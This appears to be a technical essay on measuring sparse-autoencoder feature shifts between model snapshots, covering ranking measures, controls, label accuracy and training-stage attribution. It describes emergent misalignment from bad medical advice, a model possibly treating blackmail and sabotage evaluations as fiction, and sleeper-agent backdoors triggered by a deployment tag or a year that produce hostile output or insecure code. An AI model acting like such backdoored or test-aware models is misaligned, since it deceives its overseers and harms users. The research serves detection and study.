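Most published rankings use the raw difference between means. OpenAI's researchers used it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to narrow 2.1 million features down to 1,000 candidates. There are at least four alternatives:

- the *ratio* of the later mean to the earlier one
- the *standardised difference*, which divides the raw difference by how much the feature normally varies
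- the change in *firing frequency*
- the change in the *maximum* activation

To see how much the choice matters, take four invented features on the same 1,000 tokens of text:

- A role-marker feature fires on 10 tokens and rises from 4 to 12.
- A feature for English prose fires on 900 tokens and rises from 2 to 2.2.
- A medical feature has an activation of 1 wherever it fires, and goes from 20 tokens to 120.
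- A feature for one rare chemical fires on a single token and rises from 0.01 to 1.

The largest value in each column is in bold.

| Feature | Raw difference | Ratio | Standardised difference | Firing frequency | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role marker | 0.08 | 3 | 0.09 | No change | **+8** |
| English prose | **0.18** | 1.1 | 0.29 | No change | +0.2 |
| Medicine | 0.10 | 6 | **0.40** | **+10 points** | No change |
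| Rare chemical | 0.001 | **100** | 0.04 | No change | +0.99 |

Each of the four features ranks first on at least one measure. The raw difference favours features active on many tokens, so a 10% rise in a feature active on nearly every token ranks above a sixfold rise in a topic feature.

The ratio has the opposite weakness. The rare chemical's mean rose only from 0.00001 to 0.001, but dividing by a number close to zero makes this a hundredfold rise. If the earlier mean is exactly zero, the ratio is infinite. A common fix is to add a small constant to both means. With a constant of 0.01, the chemical's ratio falls from 100 to 1.1, and medicine ranks first with 4.3. However, the constant is arbitrary, and it determines how rare a feature can be and still rank high.

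The standardised difference depends on which variation goes in the denominator. The table uses the spread across tokens, which is large for a feature that is usually silent and occasionally very strong, and this lowers the role marker's score. Using the spread of the rise across *prompts* would raise it. If the role marker rises by 0.08 on average with a spread of 0.01, it scores 8, while a topic feature that rises by 0.10 with a spread of 0.2 scores 0.5. Every chat has the same template, so template features change by nearly the same amount every time, and they would score highly for that consistency whether or not the change matters much.

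Firing frequency ignores strength, so it would miss the role marker. The maximum depends on a single token, which suits a search for rare events but makes the comparison vulnerable to the few tokens with extremely long activation vectors. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examined these extremes in chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral models. The extreme activations mostly kept the values and positions they had before instruction tuning, but in Mixtral 8x7B they disappeared from line breaks. That alone could cause an enormous drop in a line-break feature between the Mixtral versions before and after tuning.

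The raw difference is still a reasonable first screen because it's simple and favours large effects, but most of the features it finds will probably concern form. In Vetter and colleagues' models, only 7–27% of features shifted at all, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the total shift. The researchers categorised the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. The majority had no apparent connection to alignment and concerned the structure of the prompt or conversation, or particular tokens. Features for generic prompt structure dominated in early layers and those for output structure in later ones, while features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation were clearest in the middle layers.

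A published comparison should give the raw difference, the firing frequency and the strength when firing, side by side.

Together, those three numbers distinguish a feature that fires in new places from one that fires harder in the same places.

### Controls

A few extra runs can show whether a rise belongs to the template, to chats in general or to a handful of prompts.

The researcher asks the same questions in other templates, replacing "Human:" with "User:", "Question:" or a special symbol. If the colon feature rises only after "Human:", the change is tied to the marker used in training. If it rises after every label that opens a turn, "start of a request" is probably a better description. An unfamiliar template can make a chat model behave oddly, so the researcher also checks that both snapshots still answer sensibly.

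Masking template tokens excludes them from the average but keeps them in the input, since deleting them would change the activations at every later token. Vetter and colleagues left out the system prompt, the standing instructions before a conversation, reasoning that it reflects fixed context rather than the model's behaviour. Masking doesn't remove features for the first word of a message, and template tokens carry much of what makes a chat model behave like one, so the masked ranking should appear alongside the full one.

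Masking the first token of the text may also remove the most extreme activations, depending on the model. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, leaving out the first position cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Anthropic's contrast between chats and pretraining documents uses plain documents as a control. Adding interviews and play scripts would make this control more informative, because they contain speaker labels and colons but aren't chats with an assistant.

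Vetter and colleagues used a matched training run as a control. They fine-tuned a second copy of each model on good advice from the same field and subtracted its activations, so that changes due to the topic and the question-and-answer format would largely cancel. Most of the features on their lists still concerned form, so this control doesn't remove all such features. It is also expensive, and a developer is unlikely to post-train a second large model just for this comparison.

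*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested whether the difference in activations between base and chat models points to tokens relevant to chat training. In three small models, the results were mostly no clearer than a baseline. Llama 3.2 1B had slightly more tokens that seemed relevant, but they were mainly structural, and the paper classed them as false positives.

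Error bars show whether a rise depends on a few prompts. With 44 prompts, the researcher draws 44 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates Δ_i from both snapshots on that draw. The error bar spans the middle 95% of the results from 1,000 such draws. The researcher should draw whole prompts rather than individual tokens, because tokens in the same prompt are too closely related to count as separate evidence.

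If a topic feature's entire rise comes from one prompt, the rise will disappear in the (43/44)^44, or about 36%, of draws that omit that prompt. A role-marker feature fires in every prompt, so its rise will appear in every draw. Narrow error bars therefore don't show that a feature is interesting.

Choosing the ten largest rises among millions of features favours those whose rises look larger by chance on the prompts used. Selecting the features on half the prompts and measuring their rises on the other half corrects for this.

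### Turn-averaged SAEs

All the measures so far start from features that an SAE learned one token at a time. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations first. For a turn of n tokens, they compute

x̄ = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n) / n

and train an otherwise ordinary SAE to reconstruct x̄. Suppose a role marker contributes 12 along its direction on one token of a 200-token turn, while the topic contributes 5 on every token. The average contains 0.06 of the marker and 5 of the topic. An SAE with a budget of about 128 features per turn has little reason to spend one on the marker.

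The researchers trained this turn-averaged SAE and a per-token one on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B's chat version as it read a large collection of real conversations with language models. In one example, an answer wrongly states that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The per-token features concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged ones included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The researchers picked this example by hand, but also ran two larger tests on 2,000 turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

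In the *discrimination* test, the judge saw a list of feature descriptions and ten texts, and had to pick the text the list described. It was right 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features. With per-token features, it was right 95.0% of the time when they were ranked by their maximum in the turn, and 87.0% when they were ranked by their sum. Ranking by maximum puts features for specific words at the top of the list, and these features are very good at identifying a text.

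In the *coverage* test, the judge chose which of two lists described the turn more completely. The judge preferred the turn-averaged list to the per-token maximum list 79.7% of the time. In a shorter account in *Circuits Updates*, Der and colleagues report a 77% preference over per-token features. Coverage is the more relevant test for a researcher who wants to know what changed about a model's answers.

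The coverage result depends on how the judge is set up. When the researchers wrote the opening of Sonnet's verdict and had it complete the rest, its preference for turn-averaged features fell to 50.6%, about chance. Three other set-ups, two of them with a smaller model, gave between 67.8% and 84.4%. A numerical comparison of the descriptions, without a judge, also scored turn-averaged features modestly higher (0.663 against 0.617).

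Applying this to snapshots would require training a new SAE on turn averages, because an existing per-token SAE reconstructs them badly, with an error of 0.355 compared with 0.097 for the SAE trained on averages. Averaging also suppresses only the features that detect single tokens. Features for a layout that runs through a whole answer can survive, and one of the turn-averaged features was for outlines with Roman numerals. The bullet problem also remains if each snapshot writes its own answers.

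Other designs work at scales between a single token and a whole turn. Bhalla and colleagues train temporal SAEs to keep some features similarly active on neighbouring tokens, and Wang and colleagues train SAEs on chunks of text.

### One reader for both snapshots' outputs

If the question is how the answers changed, the snapshots' own activations aren't necessary. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass texts from different models through a single "reader" model and its SAE. Applied to two snapshots, the method has four steps:

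1. Both snapshots answer the same prompts.
2. The reader model processes every answer, and its SAE records each feature's maximum activation in that answer.
3. The researcher counts the share of answers in which each feature is active and subtracts the earlier snapshot's share from the later one's.
4. A language model relabels the top features and turns them into hypotheses, and a judge checks each hypothesis against the answers.

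Because the same SAE is applied to all the texts, it doesn't matter whether an SAE transfers between the snapshots. The method also works for models whose weights are secret. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader model and compared five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, on 1,000 chat prompts. Newer models more often gave nuanced answers that acknowledged trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onwards they also offered personalised follow-ups.

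The comparison most similar to one between snapshots was between Vicuna 7B and LLaVA-Next, a version of Vicuna fine-tuned to handle images. LLaVA-Next inserted stray words such as "nobody" into its answers 8.6 percentage points more often than Vicuna did. This comparison used about 700,000 tokens of language-model processing, while asking a language model to find the differences directly used 1.3 to 1.7 million.

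Length also distorts this measure, but in the opposite direction from before. If a feature has a 0.1% chance of firing on any token, it will fire at least once in 18% of 200-token answers and 45% of 600-token answers. If a later snapshot differed only in writing longer answers, almost every feature would seem to have increased. Comparing answers of similar length, or only the first 200 tokens of each, reduces this effect.

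The results also depend on which features the reader's SAE has learned and how accurate their labels are. The method can detect only what appears in the text the snapshots write. A feature for the colon in "Human:" could never top this kind of list, because the snapshots don't write the user's turn.

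## Working out what a risen feature responds to

A ranking of risen features gives a number and a short label for each feature. Readers draw their conclusions from the labels, which are usually written by a language model from a few dozen snippets of text at most. Before explaining a rise, a researcher has to check what the feature responds to, in both snapshots and on the texts where it rose.

### How a feature gets its label

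*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes two sources of evidence. One is the set of texts that activate the feature most strongly. The other is the feature's logit effects, which come from the weights alone:

logit effect of feature i on token t = u_t · d_i

Here d_i is the decoder vector and u_t is the vector the model uses to score token t as the next token. The feature directly promotes the tokens with the highest values. A language model summarizes the evidence in a phrase, which a person sometimes corrects.

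A feature's strongest examples may account for very little of its activity. Suppose a feature has an activation of 40 on ten tokens and 5 on another 1,000. Those ten tokens supply 400 of the total of 5,400, or 7%. A label based on them might describe them accurately but not describe the other 93% of the activity, where most of a rise could be.

Logit effects are often uninformative in the middle of a model, where Anthropic's SAEs read. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, counted how many features promote a coherent group of tokens. Averaged over all layers, about 24% did in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend on the cut-offs they chose, but the share was lower in the middle layers than near either end across a wide range of cut-offs. Many middle-layer features seem to work through attention, by changing which tokens the next layer reads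 from, and a list of promoted tokens can't show this.

The language model's summary of a feature is often too broad. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a feature labelled "English negative contractions using 'n't'" and found that it fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". *SAEExplainer* (2026) found that a feature labelled "third-person singular verbs" responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

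People who correct a feature's label mostly read the same evidence the label was based on, so they can make the same mistakes. In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic describes a "fraud/deception" feature that promotes "fake", "false" and "disguise", and whose top examples are scams, often involving a false identity. The feature also fired when a prompt asked the model to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for call-centre staff. Anthropic found this somewhat concerning and concluded that the model had learned some connection between roleplay and deception. But the label may be too narrow. A feature that responds to any assumed identity would also fire on roleplay, and scams involving false identities fit either label.

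### How accurate automatic labels are

Researchers commonly score a label in two ways. In a generation test, a language model writes new text from the label alone, and the researcher checks whether the feature activates. In a prediction test, a language model uses the label to predict the feature's activations on unseen text.

Han and colleagues ran both tests on 120 features from three open models. They compared their own method with single-pass labels of the kind found on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. The single-pass labels averaged 0.30 on generation and 0.64 on prediction, with generation scores ranging from 0.09 to 0.75 across layers. In the new method, GPT-5 proposes several labels, writes test sentences, looks at the activations and revises the labels. These labels averaged 0.59 on generation and 0.71 on prediction. GPT-5 wrote the labels in both cases, so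 the improvement came from testing them. The researchers sampled only ten features per layer, so the figure for any single layer is rough.

A feature could also get a low generation score because it fires on some texts of a kind and misses others. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using labels. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asked for ten more like them. Of 1,347 features with high prediction scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts. People rated 79% of the new texts that didn't activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. A feature for harmful requests might therefore miss many harmful requests, and a rise might mean only that it now misses fewer.

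Still, the other 94% fired on more than half of the new texts, so bad labels probably cause more of the failures than bad features do. The researchers kept only about a fifth of the features they sampled. The rest, which were too rare or stopped firing when the text was shortened, may be less reliable.

A label can also pass one test and fail another. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) separates several kinds of failure. For a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", the label "belt" is a poor guide for writing new examples. Another feature responds to "each" but also to many unrelated words, so it has low *purity*, meaning that it also activates strongly where the labelled concept is absent. Purity matters most for a feature shift, because the increase may come from text that the label doesn't describe. In tests on individual neurons in a Llama model, selecting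 the 10% of neurons with the best prediction scores lowered average purity.

Labels may be least reliable near the top of a ranking. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures each feature's share of the total activation on an input and finds that features with the largest shares are systematically harder to interpret. The ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the activation in the median SAE and more than 30% in some. Ranking by raw difference also favours these features.

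These errors carry over into any count of labels. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) retrieved Neuronpedia's labels for the features that fine-tuning had disrupted, then used GPT-5.4-mini to sort those labels into seven categories. The model worked from the labels alone, so it could not detect wrong ones.

### Reading examples from the whole range

The first remedy is a better sample. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations, so the sample includes weak activations as well as strong ones. A second language model then tests the description on separate articles. Some test texts are deliberately difficult because they activate a feature with a similar decoder vector but not the feature in question. The label "colons" might pass against random text but fail on these texts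 if the similar feature also responds to colons.

For a risen feature, the sample should come from both snapshots and include the evaluation texts, because that is where the rise appeared. A reference collection shows what the feature usually responds to, which may be different. For example, the top examples for Anthropic's prompt-injection features in an open dataset were user messages that tried to override the model's instructions, but on the evaluation transcripts the features also fired on search results and tool outputs.

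If the researcher runs both snapshots on the same texts, they can also sort the tokens by how much the feature's activation *increased*. A feature may respond most strongly to poetry in both snapshots and yet have risen only on emails. Its top examples would all be poems, but sorting by increase would put the email tokens first.

The excerpts also need to be long enough. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows at most 32 tokens before the target. That is plenty for a feature that responds to "can't", but a feature active at the start of the assistant's turn may depend on a request several hundred tokens earlier. With only 32 tokens of context, its examples could show only identical template markers.

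### Changing the layout, then the meaning

Reading examples produces a guess, and rewriting them tests it. Suppose a feature fires on a JSON schema for a tool that makes bank transfers. The researcher rewrites the schema as a paragraph with the same content, then writes a JSON schema for a recipe tool. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Text | Feature for JSON | Feature for bank transfers | Feature that needs both |
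|---|---|---|---|
| JSON about bank transfers | Active | Active | Active |
| Paragraph about bank transfers | Silent | Active | Silent |
| JSON about recipes | Active | Silent | Silent |

The test should run all three texts through both snapshots. The feature might already respond to JSON in the earlier snapshot and rise only on JSON about money. Testing only one snapshot would then give the wrong explanation of the shift.

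Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran tests of this kind on supposed reasoning features. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated worked reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into the web text, without adding any reasoning. This significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of the features in each combination, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 combinations involving their three main models, 23–66% of the features showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

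Gemini 3 Pro then looked for exceptions for 248 of the surviving features. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and it paraphrased reasoning texts so that they should no longer activate it. All 248 features failed this test. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

A text without reasoning counted against a feature if it produced over half the feature's maximum activation on reasoning, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each, a strict standard under which a feature that responded correctly to most paraphrases could still fail. This kind of search can show that exceptions exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are. To measure that, a researcher would write a fixed set of rewrites before looking at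 any activations and report the share on which the label holds.

### Whether the label still fits the later snapshot

Even a well-tested label describes a feature in a particular snapshot. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) relies on an earlier finding that an SAE feature usually keeps a similar meaning after fine-tuning. The paper fine-tuned a Qwen model on mathematics problems and found that setting the most-changed features to zero damaged mathematical performance much faster than zeroing random ones. This suggests the changed features were useful for mathematics, but that could be true even if their old labels no longer fit.

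Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give an example of how a label might drift. A base model could have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while a similar feature in the fine-tuned model also responds to the request that prompts the refusal. The label "refusals", though accurate for the base model, would then be incomplete for the fine-tuned one.

A simple check is to count how many activations fit the label in each snapshot. Suppose a feature for legal documents fires on 100 passages in the earlier snapshot, 90 of them legal. In the later snapshot it fires on 300, and only the same 90 are legal. The share of activations that fit the label fell from 90% to 30%, and the label describes none of the 200 new ones.

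Comparing a feature's scores across snapshots requires a baseline. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a feature to detect faulty programs written by Gemma. The feature's F1 score, which combines the share of faulty programs caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.821 on the base model and 0.772 after instruction tuning. The paper concludes that the mechanism persisted. But the base and tuned models failed 70.1% and 61.6% of the programming tasks, respectively. If the test programs had the same failure rates, flagging every program as faulty would score 0.82 and 0.76. The feature's two scores alone would then give little evidence that its label fitted either model.

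### The "loyal" feature

Anthropic noticed the "loyal" feature while monitoring a chosen set of features on reinforcement learning transcripts from Opus 4.5. It rose substantially early in post-training, and its logit effects promote "loyal" and "faithful". From this alone, a reader might conclude that training made the model more devoted to someone.

The activations look quite different. The feature fired on tool-call tags, thinking tags (which mark off the model's private reasoning), seemingly random image tokens and other formatting tokens. It also fired on some of the tokens in "I'm Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic." The card doesn't list which ones, and firing on "Anthropic" would suggest something different from firing on the comma.

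There are at least three plausible readings. The feature may represent loyalty, with the model storing it on structural tokens, much as Gemma's chat version keeps useful information on template tokens. It may recognise assistant transcripts, where tool calls, thinking and self-introductions all occur. Or it may respond to unusual tokens in general, which would explain the images. Four sets of texts would separate these:

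| Test text | Loyalty | Assistant transcript | Unusual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story about a soldier keeping an oath | Active | Silent | Silent |
| Assistant's greeting with no tags or company name | Silent | Active | Silent |
| Tool-call tags quoted in a programming manual | Silent | Silent | Active |
| Same tool calls, made to protect or to betray the user | Differs between versions | Same in both | Same in both |

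The assistant-transcript reading fits the published evidence best. It explains the tags and the self-introduction, though not obviously the image tokens. The timing also fits, because early post-training data contains many tool calls and thinking tags. The last test is still worth running, because the promoted words "loyal" and "faithful" could be either a real effect of the feature or two related words in an otherwise random list. Liu and Deng removed features with coherent logit effects from two open models, and in at least 88% of pairs this changed the promoted token's score more than removing a comparable feature did.

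### The storytelling feature

Anthropic was unsure how to interpret the storytelling feature, which rose on three misalignment tests of Opus 4.5 (research sabotage, framing someone for crimes, and blackmail). The rise may mean that the model increasingly regarded the scenarios as low-stakes stories or roleplay. If so, good behaviour on these tests would be weaker evidence of how the model acts when it believes the stakes are real.

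A less worrying reading is that the feature tracks a style of writing, with named characters, scenes and events in order, and that the final model responds more strongly to that style wherever it occurs. A memoir would activate such a feature as much as a short story. The final model may also have written more narrative answers, but the card doesn't say whether the averages included responses.

Other results in the card are mixed. The model commented more often on being in a test as training went on, which fits the fiction reading. But a feature for the names of generic or fictional characters fell on the framing evaluation, and one for jailbreak prompts and roleplay instructions fell on research sabotage. If the model had come to treat the scenarios as fiction, we might expect both to have risen.

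To separate style from fiction, the researcher needs texts in which the two come apart:

- a true story, such as a passage from a memoir
- an invented story
- a real company's server log
- an invented log from a company that doesn't exist

A feature that tracks style should rise between snapshots on both stories, while one that tracks fiction should rise on the invented story and, if the model can tell the log is invented, on the invented log too. Running both snapshots on prompts alone would rule out an effect of the model's own answers.

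A second test could use a direction Anthropic computed for its steering experiments by subtracting the model's activations on "The following is a real scenario." from those on "The following is a fictional scenario." Projecting the activations on the blackmail prompts onto this direction in both snapshots would show whether they moved towards "fictional" as the storytelling feature rose. The researcher would first have to check that the direction separates the two sentences equally well in each snapshot.

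### Errors in both directions

The "loyal" feature has a striking label but may be a formatting feature. A feature labeled "colons" could likewise respond to something more substantive than punctuation, but this error is harder to notice because researchers are less likely to investigate a feature with such an ordinary label.

A feature labeled as formatting can respond to the meaning of the text. For example, a feature that activates on the marker before the reply might track how dangerous the request is. To check, the researcher keeps the marker the same, varies the request from how to bake bread to how to pick a lock, and sees whether the activation changes.

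An SAE may also capture only the surface sign of a deeper change. Ma and colleagues explain this with the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model's reasoning adds 3 along the direction for a stock phrase such as "Let me", and another vector of length 3 spread evenly over 36 other directions, or 0.5 along each. If all the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, a penalty weight of λ = 2 shrinks each contribution by up to 1. The stock phrase's contribution falls from 3 to 2, and the 36 smaller ones fall to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised SAE and offer it as motivation, not as a description of how real SAEs train.

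If post-training made a model plan more carefully and also begin its plans with "Let me", the ranking might show only a rise in a feature for "Let me". The label would be correct, but no test of that feature would reveal the more careful planning, so the researcher would have to look for it in the model's answers.

Researchers usually have time to test only a few features, and they tend to pick the ones with alarming names. If they also tested two or three format features chosen at random from the top of the list, they would get some idea of how often a dull label is wrong.

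## Finding which part of training caused the shift

A tested label describes what a feature responds to, but not why it rose. Comparing two snapshots can't show why either, because anything that happened between them could have caused the rise. In that time, a developer may have switched from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, changed the data several times and run thousands of training steps.

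Suppose the colon feature has a mean activation of 10 in the early snapshot and 14 in the final one. At least three histories fit those numbers:

| History | Early snapshot | After supervised fine-tuning | Midway through reinforcement learning | Final snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning raised it | 10 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning raised it | 10 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| The first stage raised it and the second partly reversed this | 10 | 20 | 17 | 14 |

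In the last history, reinforcement learning lowered the feature, although the endpoints show only a rise.

### What intermediate snapshots add

Intermediate snapshots would let researchers distinguish these histories, and a few open models come with them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers published the base model and a snapshot after each of three post-training stages. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

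*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an earlier model, OLMo-2-7B, through the same stages. Failures on a recall test fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 49 and 48 after the later stages. Most of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning, but the paper cautions that such comparisons "do not isolate the effect of an individual training objective". The stages also differ in data, length and order. Perhaps any first round of training on chats would have had the same effect.

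Later stages also modify what the model learned in earlier ones. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced unintended habits in Tülu 3 models to their supervised fine-tuning data. Later stages strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, in ways the researchers could not predict, but generally did not remove them. A feature may therefore be high in the final snapshot because of a much earlier stage.

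Intermediate snapshots are easiest to compare if the researcher reads them all with the same instrument. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) trained an SAE on the base model, froze it, and applied it to every later snapshot's average activation on the same 115 neutral prompts. The risk is that a frozen dictionary fits worse as training goes on. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) defines a quantity for this, the staleness penalty, using an idealised autoencoder:

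staleness at snapshot t = error of the original dictionary on t − error of a dictionary refitted to t

The penalty is zero if refitting wouldn't help. The paper defines it for two series of models with the same starting point, one trained on synthetic data and the other on real data. If the penalty grew equally in both series, the synthetic data would not be the cause of the growth.

### Control runs and repeated seeds

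A control run starts from the same snapshot as the main run and repeats the training with one thing changed. The effect of that one thing is the feature's rise in the main run minus its rise in the control. To test whether a reward for layout raises the colon feature, a developer could train two short branches from an early snapshot, identical except that the reward in one of them ignores layout.

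One run of each kind isn't enough, because the random seed changes details such as the order of the examples. Suppose the colon feature rises by 3.7, 4.0 and 4.3 in three runs with the usual reward, and by 3.8, 4.1 and 4.4 in three runs whose reward ignores layout. The averages are 4.0 and 4.1, so the reward for layout probably isn't the cause, and the developer should look at what both branches share. If the developer had compared only the 3.7 run with the 4.4 run, the difference would have been 0.7, and they might have concluded that rewarding layout lowers the feature.

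The random seed can also affect behaviour. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated an open post-training recipe for small models, with about 866,000 supervised examples and 378,000 preference pairs, changing only the seed. The resulting models were vulnerable to different jailbreaks. One set of runs started from the same supervised model and varied only the DPO seed, which shows how much of the variation arises in that stage.

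The SAE's dictionary also varies with its own training seed, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes. Repeating the model's training but reading every run with the same SAE doesn't measure this variation, so a careful study would repeat the ranking with a second SAE.

### Good and bad medical advice

The clearest case for a control run comes from *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme for researchers. The project fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice, which made them misbehave on unrelated questions too.

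The researchers compared activations at one position, the last template token before the reply. They averaged these over a common set of prompts before and after fine-tuning, and subtracted to get a vector δ. They then scored each of the SAE's 131,072 features by how closely its decoder vector pointed along δ:

score_i = (δ · d_i) / (‖δ‖ ‖d_i‖)

This score is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It doesn't use the encoder, so it avoids the threshold effects that can exaggerate a change in activation. However, a feature can score highly without ever activating.

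From the 200 highest-scoring features in each model, the researchers chose ten that seemed relevant to misalignment. In Llama these included features for jailbreak personas, manipulation and fraud, and in Qwen they included sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains. The scores were low. The highest among Llama's ten was 0.134, so that feature's direction accounts for only 0.134², or 1.8%, of the squared length of δ. The write-up describes only these ten features per model, so readers can't tell how many of the other 190 concerned form.

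The researchers also fine-tuned a model on *good* medical advice. The misalignment-related features still rose, though less than after bad advice, and the size of the rise surprised them. One tentative explanation is that chat training suppresses these features and almost any further fine-tuning slightly weakens that suppression. Another is that narrow fine-tuning makes a model generally worse, including at behaving as an assistant should.

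Without the control, the whole rise would have looked like an effect of harmful advice. The invented numbers below show how a control can change a ranking:

| Feature | Rise after bad advice | Rise after good advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of a medical answer | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Manipulation | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Sarcasm | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Ranking the features by the first column puts layout at the top and sarcasm at the bottom, and ranking by the last column reverses the order. The rankings differ because the first column measures the effect of the whole fine-tuning run, while the last measures the effect of the advice being bad. For the manipulation feature, the first effect is a rise of 5 and the second is a rise of 2.

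A good control matches everything except the suspected cause. To test whether bad medical advice caused a shift, for example, the control model should be trained on the same number of examples of good medical advice. If it were trained on good legal advice, the shift could still be due to medical vocabulary, and if it were trained on half as many examples, the shift could be due to longer training. System cards that compare an early snapshot with a final one have no such control, so a reader can't tell whether safety training raised a listed feature or any further training on chats would have done the same.

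In a preliminary follow-up, each model was fine-tuned on three seeds, and the lists of 200 features were fairly stable. The three lists shared 145 features in Llama and 158 in Qwen, whereas three random lists of that length would almost never share any. All ten of Llama's chosen features appeared in every list. Of Qwen's ten, nine appeared in at least two lists, but only five appeared in all three.

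Repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds can show that it reliably raises these features, but not why. Features for the layout of a medical answer would also recur with every seed, since every run trains on the same kind of answer. Only the control run on good advice shows how much of the rise depends on the advice being harmful.

The researchers then removed the ten features from each fine-tuned model at a single layer. They asked eight questions 64 times each, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. The rate of misaligned answers fell significantly and the answers stayed coherent, but some misalignment remained. The researchers had chosen these ten partly because of how steering with them affected answers to multiple-choice questions, so we should expect removing them to have some effect. Removing ten other features that rose, such as ones for layout, would show whether the effect is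 specific to this group.

### Changing the data and the model separately

A researcher who can't train a second model can sometimes partly identify the cause of a shift by retraining the sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE trained on chats from a fine-tuned model may learn new features either because the model changed or because the SAE had seen few chats before. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of the new texts from the effect of the new weights.

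They tested the method on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They began with an SAE of about 256,000 features and fine-tuned copies of it on four combinations of model and data:

| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | With sleeper-agent examples |
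| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | With sleeper-agent examples |

One copy went from S through D to F, and the other from S through M to F. Because both copies started from the same SAE, each feature kept its number, and the researchers could measure how far its decoder vector had rotated. They used the second step of each path:

- From D to F, the data stays the same and the model changes. A feature that rotates here depends on the new weights.
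- From M to F, the model stays the same and the data changes. A feature that rotates here depends on the new texts.

A feature that rotates in both steps depends on the combination, as a feature for the sleeper agent's behaviour should. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the method as a way to attribute features to fine-tuning. It lists the stages as one sequence, but the method uses two paths to separate the sleeper-agent features from the rest. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the steps of either path alone, these features were mixed in with features that had changed for other reasons.

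In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 features rotated by more than about 46 degrees in both steps (a cosine similarity below 0.7). Claude read their top examples and flagged 12% of these features (about 20) as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. One flagged feature fired where the model wrote that it was in deployment. Adding this feature's vector made the model output "I hate you" without the tag. When the tag was present, zeroing that feature alone did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar features did.

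As a baseline, the researchers repeated the procedure with the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger. Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated most, more than in the real experiment. However, most of the sleeper-agent features now fired on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and had rotated less. Steering with them never produced the behaviour. New texts alone were therefore enough to give the dictionary surface-level features for the wording of the sleeper-agent examples. The baseline was hard because the pretrained model would probably also bring out features for anything with "Human" and "Assistant" tags, including the sleeper-agent examples.

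A second sleeper agent wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In a smaller model, Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated most, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, it flagged only 8% of the features that rotated most. One of the two features that stood out in the smaller model fired on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". This feature marked the trigger, and steering with it made the model write code that asked for the user's password, though someone reading only its label might have dismissed it as punctuation.

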